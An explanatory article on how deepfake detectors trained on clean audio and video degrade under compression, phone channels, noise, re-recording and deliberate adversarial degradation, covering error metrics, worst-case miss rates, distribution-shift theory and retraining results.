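# How deepfake detectors trained on clean audio and video perform when an adversary degrades the input

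## What does a deepfake detector do, and what is clean training data?

A deepfake is a recording of a voice, a face or a whole scene that someone has synthesised or altered with machine learning, realistically enough to give a false impression of who said or did what. Common kinds are text-to-speech in a cloned voice; voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's; face swaps; reenactment, which uses one person's expressions to drive another person's face; and lip-sync edits, which redraw the mouth to fit new words. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer kind, video of entire events generated from a text prompt.

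A deepfake detector is a model that scores how likely a clip is to be synthetic or manipulated. Its developers train it on labelled examples of genuine recordings, which researchers call bona fide, and fakes, which speech researchers also call spoofs. Most published detectors learned from examples in very good condition. The clips people want to check tend to be in worse condition because they have passed through a phone network or messaging app, and whoever released a fake could have degraded it first.

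### From clip to decision

A typical research detector given a nine-second voicemail converts it to 16,000 samples per second and trims it to four seconds, which leaves 64,000 numbers. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes two baseline systems, supplied to challenge participants, that work this way. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research groups run their detectors on a shared collection of genuine and fake speech. The model's front end turns the numbers into features, a description of the sound in which traces of synthesis should stand out. The back end turns the features into a single score, and the system flags any clip whose score reaches a threshold set beforehand.

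Video needs more preparation. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) tracked the face through each video, cropped a region 1.3 times the size of the face, and gave the crop to a classifier that judged each frame separately. Judging the whole video requires a further rule, such as averaging the frame scores. The preparation can remove evidence. Networks take images of a fixed size, and in *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?*, Le, Tariq and colleagues (2023) found that shrinking a face to fit makes the fine detail of different datasets, genuine and fake, more similar, while cropping a central patch at the original scale preserves the differences.

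The best threshold depends on how common fakes are and how bad each kind of error is. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip. Genuine clips are then 19 times as common as fakes, so the share of genuine clips flagged counts 19/10, or 1.9 times, as much as the share of fakes let through. A bank that expects one fake in ten thousand calls would get a very different weight.

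### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector gives five fake clips scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five genuine clips scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05.

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector misses one fake and flags no genuine clips. The miss rate, the share of fakes it fails to flag, is 20%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine clips it flags, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches the last fake but also flags two genuine clips, so the miss rate falls to zero and the false-alarm rate rises to 40%. At 0.4, the detector makes one error of each kind, so both rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER), the figure that speech papers quote most.

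The AUC, which video papers prefer, does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all fake-genuine pairs in which the fake has the higher score. Here the fake scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs, all except the fake at 0.3 against the genuine clip at 0.5, so the AUC is 0.96. Random guessing gives 0.5.

(Anyone who goes on to the speech papers should watch the vocabulary. In the ASVspoof 5 paper a "miss" is a genuine clip rejected, the reverse of the usage here.)

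Both summary figures make a detector look better in one respect than it would in use. Finding the EER threshold requires knowing which clips are fake, and nobody running a detector on incoming calls knows that. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, therefore also reports a pooled EER, which applies one threshold to the combined scores from all 14 of its test sets. One detector, XLSR-Mamba, had an average EER of 14.2% when each test set had its own threshold and a pooled EER of 20.1%, evidently because its scores sat at different levels in different sets. Degradation can shift scores in the same way, which leaves a threshold tuned on good recordings in the wrong place even if the detector still ranks clips as well as before.

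### The main families

Speech detectors differ mostly in the front end, which converts audio into the network's input. The oldest approach computes a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing energy. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses two variants, the log-spectrogram and the constant-Q transform, which space the frequencies differently. The designer decides in advance how to represent the sound, and the network classifies the result.

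Raw-waveform detectors process audio samples directly, without first converting them to a spectrogram. RawNet2 passes the samples through a bank of 20 filters, then through convolutional layers and a recurrent layer that condenses the whole clip into one representation. AASIST starts from a RawNet2-style encoder and adds graph attention, which weighs relations between different moments and different frequency bands. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) describes graph attention as particularly strong against advanced synthesis.

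The third approach puts a fairly small classifier on top of a large model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, that was already trained on a great deal of unlabeled speech. These self-supervised detectors are big. For example, AASIST has about 0.3 million parameters on its own and about 318 million with a wav2vec 2.0 front end. The added size usually improves accuracy. In results that Dowerah and colleagues published in September 2025, the best open self-supervised detector averaged 13.8% EER over the 14 test sets, while RawNet2 and AASIST averaged around 35%. But a self-supervised detector with a HuBERT front end averaged 33%, so using a pretrained model does not guarantee a low error rate.

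The simplest video detectors analyze single frames, checking for odd texture, a visible seam where the new face meets the old head, or mismatched lighting. They need little enough computation for screening at scale, but they cannot detect flicker or an unnatural blink, which show up only across frames. Detectors that model motion can use those cues, but according to Gazis and colleagues, they need more computation and a long enough clip, and compression or a changed frame rate may weaken them.

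Other detectors compare picture and sound. *Deepfake Detection in Social Media* (2026) describes one that combines small mismatches between lips and speech with a broader mismatch in rhythm between face and voice, and it cites a survey that rates audio-visual timing the most reliable cue across types of manipulation. Silent clips lack this cue, and dubbing can disrupt it. Some detectors instead examine the frequency spectrum of an image or estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour. Both methods depend on very faint signals. Gazis and colleagues would treat a pulse reading only as supporting evidence, since compression, poor light and make-up all corrupt it.

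### What "clean" means

Clean media are recordings at or near their original quality. The standard example in speech research is ASVspoof 2019, described by Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) in *ASVspoof 2019*. Its genuine speech comes from a collection of 107 English speakers, recorded in a chamber with sound-absorbing walls at 96,000 samples per second and then reduced to 16,000. The training portion for synthetic speech uses 20 of those speakers and contains 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes made by six synthesis and conversion systems. The organisers had telephone banking in mind as one use, but no clip in this part of the set had been sent over a telephone line. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, acknowledge that the signals in the earlier editions had no added noise, reverberation or channel variation, and that such conditions are unrealistic.

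Of the twelve open detectors on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard in 2025, eleven had been trained on ASVspoof 2019. Its successor, ASVspoof 5, draws its genuine speech from a source with more than 4,000 speakers recorded on many kinds of devices, so its training clips sound less like studio recordings. But its compressed clips are in the evaluation set, not the training set.

Commercial systems have improved faster than open ones. The best of three commercial entrants in the 2025 tables had an EER of 9.9% on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites later leaderboard entries from four companies with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%, and claims 0.14% for its own detector. A vendor wrote the paper, and the entries were trained under different rules, but the 2025 figures should still not be treated as the current state of the art.

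In video, "clean" has a looser meaning. FaceForensics++ starts from 1,000 YouTube videos, which Rössler and colleagues screened by hand for unobstructed, nearly front-facing faces before running three manipulation methods on them. They supply the results in raw, lightly compressed and heavily compressed versions. YouTube had already compressed the source videos once, so even for the raw version "clean" means only that nobody compressed the video again after the manipulation. Le and colleagues trained a single-frame detector on the raw version, and its accuracy fell from 98% to about 61% on the lightly compressed version, which Rössler and colleagues describe as visually nearly lossless.

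### What happens to a clip afterwards

A clip has usually been through lossy compression, often several rounds of it, before it reaches a detector. An encoder breaks the signal into components, keeps fairly exact values for the ones people notice, and rounds off or discards the rest. A decoder then rebuilds something that sounds or looks similar. The bitrate, the number of bits used for each second, limits how much of the signal survives. In the ASVspoof 2021 test, uncompressed speech runs at about 250 kilobits per second, and speech compressed with the GSM mobile-phone codec runs at 13. For clips posted online, Liu and colleagues used MP3, M4A and OGG at bitrates down to 20 to 32 kilobits per second. They sometimes applied one format after another, as happens when somebody downloads a file and uploads it elsewhere. Video is usually compressed with the H.264 codec.

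Neural codecs such as EnCodec compress audio with a trained network, which rebuilds the sound from a very compact code. It can therefore be unclear whether to label the rebuilt speech genuine or fake. ASVspoof 5 still counts genuine speech as genuine after EnCodec has processed it, whereas Speech DF Arena includes a test set, CodecFake, for attacks that neural codecs produce.

Calls also lower the sampling rate. Sound at 16,000 samples per second can carry frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. At 8,000 samples per second, the rate of older phone lines, everything above 4,000 hertz is lost, and converting the file back to the higher rate does not restore it. Reducing a picture's resolution does the same to fine detail. A call's codec depends on the network. *UR Channel-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection System for ASVspoof 2021* (2021) groups codecs into landline (μ-law and A-law), mobile (GSM and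 AMR) and internet (G.722 and SILK, among others), and notes that transmission also loses packets, leaving gaps for the receiver to fill. A single call may involve several codecs. For one ASVspoof 2021 condition, the organisers called from a smartphone in Spain, through the public phone network, to an internet phone system, and did not know which codecs were used along the way.

Noise adds an unrelated signal to the speech. Engineers state its strength relative to the speech as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 decibels the speech and noise are equally powerful, and at 10 the speech has ten times the power. In reverberation, walls and furniture reflect delayed, weakened copies of the speech itself, and these copies blur each sound into the next.

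Re-recording combines most of the above. Someone plays the clip through a loudspeaker and records it with a microphone, so the result is affected by the loudspeaker's colouring, the room's echoes and background noise, and the microphone's limits. Screen recording is the equivalent for video. The recorder captures the picture at the display's size and frame rate and re-encodes it, and the new file lacks any information the original carried about its history.

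### Who does the degrading

Different people can apply the same MP3 compression at the same bitrate. A platform, for example, compresses whatever its users upload, whether genuine or fake. The ASVspoof 2021 phone test imitates this by sending both kinds of clip through the same channels. Under those conditions, low quality is unrelated to authenticity, so a developer can reasonably treat it as irrelevant. The UR system's design reflects this view that a detector should not look for artefacts caused by transmission.

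Users with poor connections don't choose to degrade their audio and video, but the degradation repeatedly affects the same people because of where they live or what phone they can afford. Nearly all of what they send is genuine, so the risk they face is false alarms, especially on low-bandwidth video calls.

An adversary who releases a fake can choose the kind and strength of degradation, apply it to the fake alone, and, if a detector is available to query, keep trying until the detector misses it. This is called evasion. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tests one form of it by playing synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recording it, with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The reverse attack, framing, alters genuine footage so that a detector flags it. In both cases quality and authenticity are no longer independent,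 which makes this an unusual kind of distribution shift. The obvious countermeasure, treating poor quality as suspicious, would wrongly cast doubt on genuine recordings from people with poor connections.

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million during a video conference in which several of the colleagues on screen were synthetic. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* reports that financial reconciliation uncovered the fraud weeks later and that automated forensics played no part. A detector on that call would have had to work with video that the conferencing software had already compressed. The article, summarising researchers at the Vector Institute, says the field's least tested assumption is that detection cues survive Zoom, Teams or a re-upload.

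The other case went the opposite way. On 12 March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, appeared in a video about the conflict with Iran, and a low-resolution freeze-frame from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. The fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact explained that the extra finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. But Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the footage was AI-generated, citing the six fingers as evidence, as Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* for the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM. Grok is not a purpose-built detector, and Chowdhury does not suggest that anyone lowered the resolution on purpose. Netanyahu's team kept trying to prove that he was alive, and each attempt drew new claims of fabrication.

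## In what sense is deliberate degradation a distribution shift?

Most machine learning assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same probability distribution as its training examples. *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) defines dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. Its examples include innocent causes, such as a change of lighting, as well as spammers who write messages unlike those the filter was trained on.

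A deepfake detector fits this definition easily. Drawing an example from the training distribution P means drawing a label y, genuine or fake, and then a clip x of that kind, so P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y). The adversary picks a degradation T from the set that a given test assumes is available, and the detector has to score T(x) instead of x. The label stays the same, since a cloned voice is still a cloned voice after passing through a phone codec.

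### Only the fakes move

Someone who releases a fake doesn't control other people's recordings. In the simplest model, the share of fakes and the genuine clips stay the same, and only P(x | fake) changes.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering with an adversary who may rewrite spam but not innocent messages. After the rewriting, the probability of a given message among the spam is the sum of the original probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would rewrite into it.

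Deliberate degradation raises the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate, because the adversary degrades only the fakes. Suppose a degradation lowers the score of every fake in the earlier ten-clip example by 0.3, with the threshold at 0.55. Four of the five fakes now pass, up from one, and the false-alarm rate is still zero. An operator who monitors only complaints from wrongly flagged users would not notice the change.

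Deliberate degradation changes P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, even though no clip changes its label. It therefore differs from covariate shift, the kind of shift the literature treats most often, in which the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose 1,000 clips include 50 fakes, and one clip in ten of either kind is heavily compressed. Then 95 genuine clips and 5 fakes are compressed, so a compressed clip has a 5% chance of being fake, the same as any other clip. If the adversaries now compress all their fakes, 50 of the 145 compressed clips are fake, and the chance rises to 34%. A phone network that compresses everything alike comes much closer to covariate shift, because its compression carries no information about the label.

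Framing is the mirror image. There the genuine clips move, and everything below about miss rates applies to false-alarm rates instead.

### Three miss rates

When an adversary can degrade fakes in several ways, how often a detector misses them depends on who chooses the degradation and how much they know. Let m(x, T) be 1 if the detector misses fake x after degradation T, and 0 if it flags x. Suppose three degradations are allowed, and the detector misses 10% of fakes under the first, 20% under the second and 30% under the third.

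| Miss rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | mean over T of the mean over x of m(x, T) | 20% |
| Worst single degradation | maximum over T of the mean over x of m(x, T) | 30% |
| Worst for each clip | mean over x of the maximum over T of m(x, T) | 30% to 60% |

Each rate is at least as large as the one above it. The step from 20% to 30% holds because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. For the next step, if a fixed degradation gets a particular fake past the detector, the best degradation for that fake does too. Choosing the degradation clip by clip therefore lets through every fake that any fixed choice, including the worst one, lets through, and perhaps more.

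The per-clip figure is a range because the three miss rates don't show which fakes the detector missed. Suppose that, of 100 fakes, 10 pass under the mildest degradation, 20 under the next and 30 under the third. If the 10 are among the 20 and the 20 are among the 30, choosing the degradation clip by clip gains the adversary nothing, and the figure is 30%. If no fake is in more than one group, it is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60%. If the misses are statistically independent, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The per-clip figure therefore can't be calculated from a paper that reports only the error rate for each condition, and here it could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

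The average miss rate and the per-clip rate both depend on the fraction of the allowed set that gets each fake past the detector. The average miss rate is the mean of those fractions, and the per-clip rate is the share of fakes whose fraction is above zero. A fake that gets past the detector under one codec setting in a thousand therefore adds almost nothing to the average but counts in full toward the per-clip rate. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) makes the same distinction for random noise. It measures the probability that a classifier's answer stays the same under the noise, whereas adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one.

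The average also depends on how the degradations are weighted. With 80% of the weight on the mildest degradation and 10% on each of the others, it drops from 20% to 13%, while both worst-case figures stay the same. Those weights make sense for a channel that operates independently of the detector, such as a platform's own compression, where the frequency of each setting can be measured. They make much less sense for an adversary. An adversary who has learned that a certain setting tends to work, and uses it on everything, produces the worst-single rate. To produce the per-clip rate, the adversary has to know which version of each fake will pass, normally by trying the versions on the detector or on a good copy of it.

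The adversary's allowed options should always include leaving the clip unchanged. Otherwise, the worst-case miss rate in a test could be lower than the miss rate on clean fakes.

Both worst-case rates fit the framework of distributionally robust optimisation, which judges a model by the worst distribution in a set. For the worst single degradation, the set holds one distribution per T. For the per-clip rate, the set is far larger, with one distribution for every rule that assigns a degradation to each clip. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) notes a similar ordering, in which the risk when each example can move separately is an upper bound on the risk when the mean of the whole distribution shifts.

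### From spam to a sliding scale

In spam-filtering experiments from 2004, Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when nobody had altered them, and all 481 after a simulated spammer had added words. The test collection also held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter used naive Bayes, which gives each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is high enough. The spammer could add words but not remove any. Each added word cost one unit and a message that got through earned 20, so the limit was 20 words.

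Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to account for this. When it estimates how likely a message is to be spam, it includes the probability of every spam message that the spammer would have disguised as that one. It missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the old filter had missed on untouched spam, and flagged no legitimate mail, where the old filter had flagged two messages. They attribute the improvement on legitimate mail to the fact that an adversary rarely sends spam unaltered, so a legitimate message that looks a bit like raw spam becomes less suspicious. When the spammer could instead swap words for synonyms, the old filter missed 408 and the new one 164. These are very good results, but the new filter was tested against exactly the spammer it was designed for, and each side knew the other's costs.

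In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) drop the costs but still limit the adversary, which can delete at most K features of an input, such as pixels of an image or words of an email, by setting them to zero. They train the classifier to minimize its loss under the most damaging deletion. They also separate the two worst cases in the table above. In their main version, the adversary can delete different features from each example, and in the alternative it must delete the same features from all of them. They call the alternative "less pessimistic", which follows from the argument given earlier.

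The more pessimistic version, which picks the worst deletion for each image separately, is much easier to compute. For a linear classifier, that deletion is the K pixels that contribute most to the right answer. There is no such shortcut for finding the one deletion that is worst across all images, and a 784-pixel image has more than 10²² different sets of ten pixels. Degradations of speech and video usually come from a short list of codecs and settings, so a tester can run the detector on all of them and compute both worst cases.

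Unlike the spammer of 2004, this adversary can alter both real and fake recordings, so it can make fakes pass as real and get real recordings flagged as fake. In the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis connected the method to the theory of distribution shift. They defined the shift by a class of possible transformations, which amounts to the set of changes the adversary is allowed to make.

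By 2020 most of the work on chosen perturbations concerned neural networks and images. The review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, separates random noise, which is statistically independent of the input and the network, from adversarial perturbations, which somebody computes against a particular network. The two lines of research had their own benchmarks and mostly ignored each other. (A mathematical link between them does exist, and it matters for how much an adversary gains by searching.)

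*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) connects the average and worst cases through a single parameter, q. For each input, the method raises the loss under every perturbation to the power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. (The loss is a penalty that grows when a model is confidently wrong.) With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts. The paper states this for smooth losses, and a count of misses is not smooth, but the same arithmetic works for a finite list of degradations. In the case above, where 60 fakes in 100 each pass under exactly one of the three degradations, the figure is 20% at q = 1, 35% at q = 2 and 54% at q = 10, and it approaches 60% as q grows. The scale runs from the average to the per-clip rate, and no particular value of q corresponds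 to the miss rate under the worst single degradation.

One of their experiments comes fairly close to ordinary media handling. They let small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection be flipped, rotated by up to 10 degrees, rescaled by up to 10% and cropped by up to 4 pixels. A network with standard training had an average loss of 0.45 over these changes. The worst losses their search found averaged 5.6, about twelve times as high, and the true worst case may be higher still because the search did not try every possible change.

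The parameter q has caught on less well as a practical tool. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that the intermediate objective takes too much computation to use in training, and that q is hard to choose because no value clearly corresponds to a particular kind of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also says q is hard to choose, and adds that training on random perturbations from a known distribution has not produced classifiers that withstand challenging perturbations. Nobody seems to dispute that the middle ground exists. A tester reporting a result for it would do better to describe an adversary, such as one who can try five versions of each fake, than to state that q is 10.

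### Can there be a shift without a fixed destination?

Deliberate degradation differs from an ordinary distribution shift because the new distribution depends on the detector. If the detector changes, the adversary changes the degradation T in response, so it is unclear which distribution to test on. Dalvi and colleagues noted in 2004 that methods for "concept drift" allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

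A game-theoretic approach specifies the adversary's options instead of the test distribution. Once the detector is running and its threshold is set, the per-clip miss rate is a fixed upper limit on the share of fakes that can get through. This limit holds however the adversary reacts, provided that the adversary makes only allowed changes.

That number depends heavily on who moves last. Suppose detector A misses 10% of compressed fakes and 40% of re-recorded ones, and detector B does the reverse. A defender who knows the degradation before choosing a detector can hold the miss rate to 10%, but an adversary who knows which detector is running can raise it to 40%. If the defender tosses a coin for each clip and the adversary has to commit without seeing the result, the miss rate is 25% whatever the adversary does. If the adversary also splits the fakes evenly, neither side can gain by changing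 its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Randomizing doesn't help against an adversary who can resubmit the same fake until the weaker detector comes up. Whoever releases a deepfake normally moves after the detector's developers, so 40% is the safer figure to plan with.

The equilibrium is hard to find outside toy examples. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists when every change is either available at a fixed cost or impossible, but calculating it requires knowing exactly how probable every message is. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as theirs, also says that computing equilibria in such general games becomes overly complex.

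In practice, the contest between detector and adversary may never settle. When Dalvi and colleagues had a spam filter and a spammer who could only add words take turns adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two values indefinitely. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, the filter learns to associate them with spam, the spammer drops them, and eventually the filter treats them as legitimate again. The compression example could go the same way. A detector that learned the new proportions and flagged every compressed clip would wrongly flag 95 genuine recordings and catch all 50 fakes until the adversaries stopped compressing. The ceiling therefore applies to only one version of the detector and must be recomputed after retraining.

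The estimated error can also be too high. Globerson and his co-authors acknowledge that real spammers may not know the details of the filter, which would make them weaker than the adversary in the model. Spammers also evade filters in order to sell a product, so Dalvi's adversary stops altering a message when the changes cost more than a successful delivery is worth.

### Robust to which shift?

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether hardening a model against deliberate degradation also helps it cope with accidental degradation. Calling deliberate degradation a distribution shift suggests that a deepfake detector would benefit in this way.

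Rice and colleagues compared three ways of training a network on CIFAR-10, using perturbations that could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. In adversarial training, the network learns at every step from the most damaging perturbation that a search can find.

| Training | Average loss, random perturbation | Loss, worst perturbation found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 18.142 |
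| On randomly perturbed copies | 0.405 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 1.411 |

Training on random copies gave the lowest average loss of the three but barely reduced the worst-case loss. Adversarial training cut the worst-case loss to less than a tenth but had the highest average loss. Which network is best depends on whether the user will face average or worst-case inputs.

Random perturbation is still an artificial test. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examines natural shift, particularly in spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with it. For example, most waterbirds in a photo collection may appear in front of water. If a model judges by the bird alone, an adversary can spend its whole budget on changing the bird. If the model also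 uses the background, the adversary has to split that budget, so adversarial training encourages the model to use the background. This can mislead the model when a waterbird is photographed on land. In the paper's linear model, adversarial training always increases reliance on spurious features when the limit applies to the total size of the change. When the limit applies to each feature separately, this happens only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the real ones. The paper also tests twenty adversarially trained networks on five image benchmarks and finds that they rely on backgrounds more than networks with standard training do.

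In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) agree that the trade-off persists in many cases but find exceptions. When the perturbation to each feature was limited separately and the spurious cue was only moderately reliable in the training set, training on perturbed data made the classifier rely less on that cue. The same held for a highly reliable cue if the real feature was easy enough to learn. Their evidence, which consists of theory and experiments on synthetic data, is more limited than the evidence from the twenty networks, but it weakens the case that the trade-off is unavoidable.

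None of these experiments involved speech, faces or codecs. A speech detector could also rely on a misleading background cue, such as a room sound that only the genuine training clips share, but researchers would need to measure whether hardening increases that reliance in each detector. The experiments support only the narrow inference that a detector's good performance against deliberately chosen degradation is weak evidence of how it handles recordings from people who merely have bad phones, and vice versa.

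### Who draws up the allowed set?

All three miss rates depend on a list of permitted changes that somebody chose. The list needs some limit. Globerson and Roweis explain that if the adversary could delete every feature, the classifier would have no access to the true data. Similarly, an adversary allowed to replace a clip with silence would evade every detector but deceive nobody. Choosing a particular limit takes judgement. Dalvi and colleagues allowed 20 words because they had set the reward at 20 and the penalty per word at 1. Globerson and Roweis chose their limit, K, by trying values on held-out data that had been through the same deletions as the test set. A defender facing a real adversary would not have such data.

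A degradation should count as a possible attack if the fake still deceives its target afterwards, for example if an employee would still take the voice for their boss's. Work on images usually allows only changes too small for people to notice, but that limit doesn't suit degradation. The GSM phone codec audibly alters nearly every sample of a recording, and listeners accept the result because phone calls sound like that. Deciding which degradations qualify takes listening tests or a close look at real frauds, and two careful testers could reach different answers.

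The choice of degradations also affects the three rates differently. If the earlier example included a fourth degradation under which the detector misses nothing, the average would fall from 20% to 15% with no change to the detector. The worst-case rates would stay the same, because adding a degradation can never lower them. A developer can therefore make the average look better by adding easy conditions, but can make a worst-case rate look better only by leaving out hard ones. Hard conditions are easy to leave out because degradations can be combined in so many ways. Three degradations, applied singly or two in a row, make 12 conditions, and re-recording multiplies that by the number of loudspeaker and microphone pairings.

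When T is a neural codec, even the assumption that it leaves the label unchanged depends on how "synthetic" is defined. Flagging genuine speech that the codec has rebuilt is a false alarm under the ASVspoof 5 rule but a correct detection under a rule that treats all machine-generated sound as synthetic.

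## Why do clean-trained detectors fail on degraded media?

Degrading the input can defeat a detector by destroying the traces of synthesis, so that nothing in the file distinguishes the fake from a genuine recording. It can also alter the traces without removing them, so that a model trained on clean media doesn't recognise them. Better training can fix only the second problem.

To find out whether a detector failed because its training media didn't match the test clips or because degradation destroyed the evidence, researchers retrain the same model on media degraded in the same way as the test clips. Any performance it regains had been lost to the mismatch. If performance stays low, the evidence may be gone, or it may remain in a form this model can't use.

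### What retraining recovers

Rössler and colleagues trained a separate version of each detector on each of the three quality levels in FaceForensics++, so a mismatch between training and test quality should have little effect on their results. They also asked 143 people, mostly computer science students, to judge 60 images each. The table gives the percentage of images judged correctly.

| | Raw | Light compression | Heavy compression |
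|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | 72 | 71 | 61 |
| Hand-crafted pixel statistics | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.4 |
| MesoNet, a small network | 96.5 | 85.5 | 75.7 |
| XceptionNet, a large network | 99.4 | 97.5 | 85.5 |

(These figures are from the first version of the paper, with three manipulation methods. Rössler and colleagues added a fourth, NeuralTextures, in the version published at a conference later in 2019.)

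Much of the evidence of manipulation survived heavy compression, since XceptionNet still judged 85% of the heavily compressed images correctly. The hand-crafted method did worse than people on the same images, which alone would have suggested that the evidence was gone. A retrained model's success shows that some evidence survived, but its failure doesn't show that none did, because another model may still succeed. Rössler and colleagues found that more training images also helped, most of all on low-quality video.

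XceptionNet lost only two points under light compression when it had trained on lightly compressed video. The raw-trained network of Le and colleagues, described earlier, lost about 37 points at the same setting. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks and different mixtures of fakes, but the gap is far too wide for evidence destroyed by compression to explain most of the larger drop.

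Part of that drop came from a misplaced threshold. Le's detector had an AUC of 0.788 on the compressed clips, which is poor but well above chance. If the scores of genuine and fake clips had followed bell curves of equal width, a new threshold chosen for compressed clips would have given an accuracy of about 71%, recovering ten of the 37 lost points without retraining.

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison on the same dataset, FaceForensics++. The dataset's compression levels are set by the constant rate factor (CRF), an H.264 encoder setting that discards more data as it rises. Light compression is CRF 23 and heavy compression is CRF 40. Three published detectors trained only at CRF 23 lost 12.8, 13.2 and 21.9 points of AUC when tested at CRF 40. The detector that lost 12.8 points was an Xception network. An Xception network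 trained on six compression levels, from uncompressed to CRF 40, lost only 1.9 points, from 0.987 to 0.968. The mismatch between training and test compression therefore accounted for about 11 of the 12.8 points.

The training set didn't need to include the heaviest compression level to give most of the improvement there. A smaller network trained on everything up to CRF 36 kept 88% of the improvement at CRF 40 that the full set had given (uncertainty interval 75% to 103%). These results cover face fakes made with methods from 2019 and 2020 and compressed once after manipulation, so they may not hold for newer generators or repeated uploads.

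Aliyev and Rustamov's heavy-compression result looks much better than the 85% in the table partly because the measures differ. XceptionNet classified single frames, whereas Aliyev and Rustamov averaged the scores of 32 frames from each video, which can combine evidence too weak to classify any one frame.

Degradation does destroy some of the evidence that detectors use. In *DiffFake* (2025), a detector did worse when trained and tested at CRF 40 than when trained and tested at CRF 23, which is lighter compression. In *Robust Deepfake Detection* (Le-Phan, Le et al., 2026), every model failed when part of the face was extremely blurred, including models trained on blurred images. The blur smeared the edge where the new face meets the old head, and apparently no other clue was strong enough to reveal the fake.

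### A limit on every detector

If every clip, genuine or fake, passes through the same codec, compression can't improve the best possible detector. Anyone with the original clips could compress them and then run the best detector for compressed clips, with the same errors.

Processing a signal can't add information about where it came from, by a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. This also holds for random changes such as added noise, provided the noise doesn't depend on whether the clip is fake.

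The argument fails when only the fakes go through the codec, because running the codec on the originals would then require knowing which are fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector can observe only whether a clip's fine detail is smooth or rough, and that 90% of fakes but only 10% of genuine clips are smooth. The last column is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate under the best available rule, so 50% is no better than guessing.

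| Change | Smooth fakes | Smooth genuine clips | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Codec smooths half the rough clips, both kinds | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| Same codec, fakes only | 95% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Noise roughens 8 in 9 smooth clips, fakes only | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Applying the codec only to the fakes makes them easier to catch, because the smoothing it causes is a clue. If the adversary adds the noise instead, the fakes can't be distinguished from genuine clips by their smoothness. Changing only the fakes can therefore help either side, and a sensible adversary will look for a change that makes them resemble ordinary genuine recordings.

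The inequality limits the best possible detector, but a poor one can still improve after compression. *SynthForensics* (2026) reports tests of published detectors on generated videos of people. The leading face detectors lost 25 to 40 points of AUC between raw video and CRF 40. Three methods built for synthetic video held steady or rose by up to 6.7 points, but they had been near chance on the raw clips. A detector's results may barely change under compression because it already performed poorly on raw video.

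### Fine detail, and a phone call worked through

Generators tend to leave traces in the finest detail of a picture and the highest frequencies of a sound, and lossy codecs discard data in those same places. The damage depends on how much the encoder discards, and re-encoding alone does little harm. In *SynthForensics*, converting raw clips to H.264 at CRF 0, which discards practically nothing, changed average results by at most one point.

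A detector that expects 16,000 audio samples per second might divide the range from 0 to 8,000 hertz into 20 bands of 400 hertz and measure the energy in each. An older phone line removes everything above 4,000 hertz, which leaves the top ten bands almost empty and erases any evidence they held. Converting the call back to the format the detector expects does not restore that evidence.

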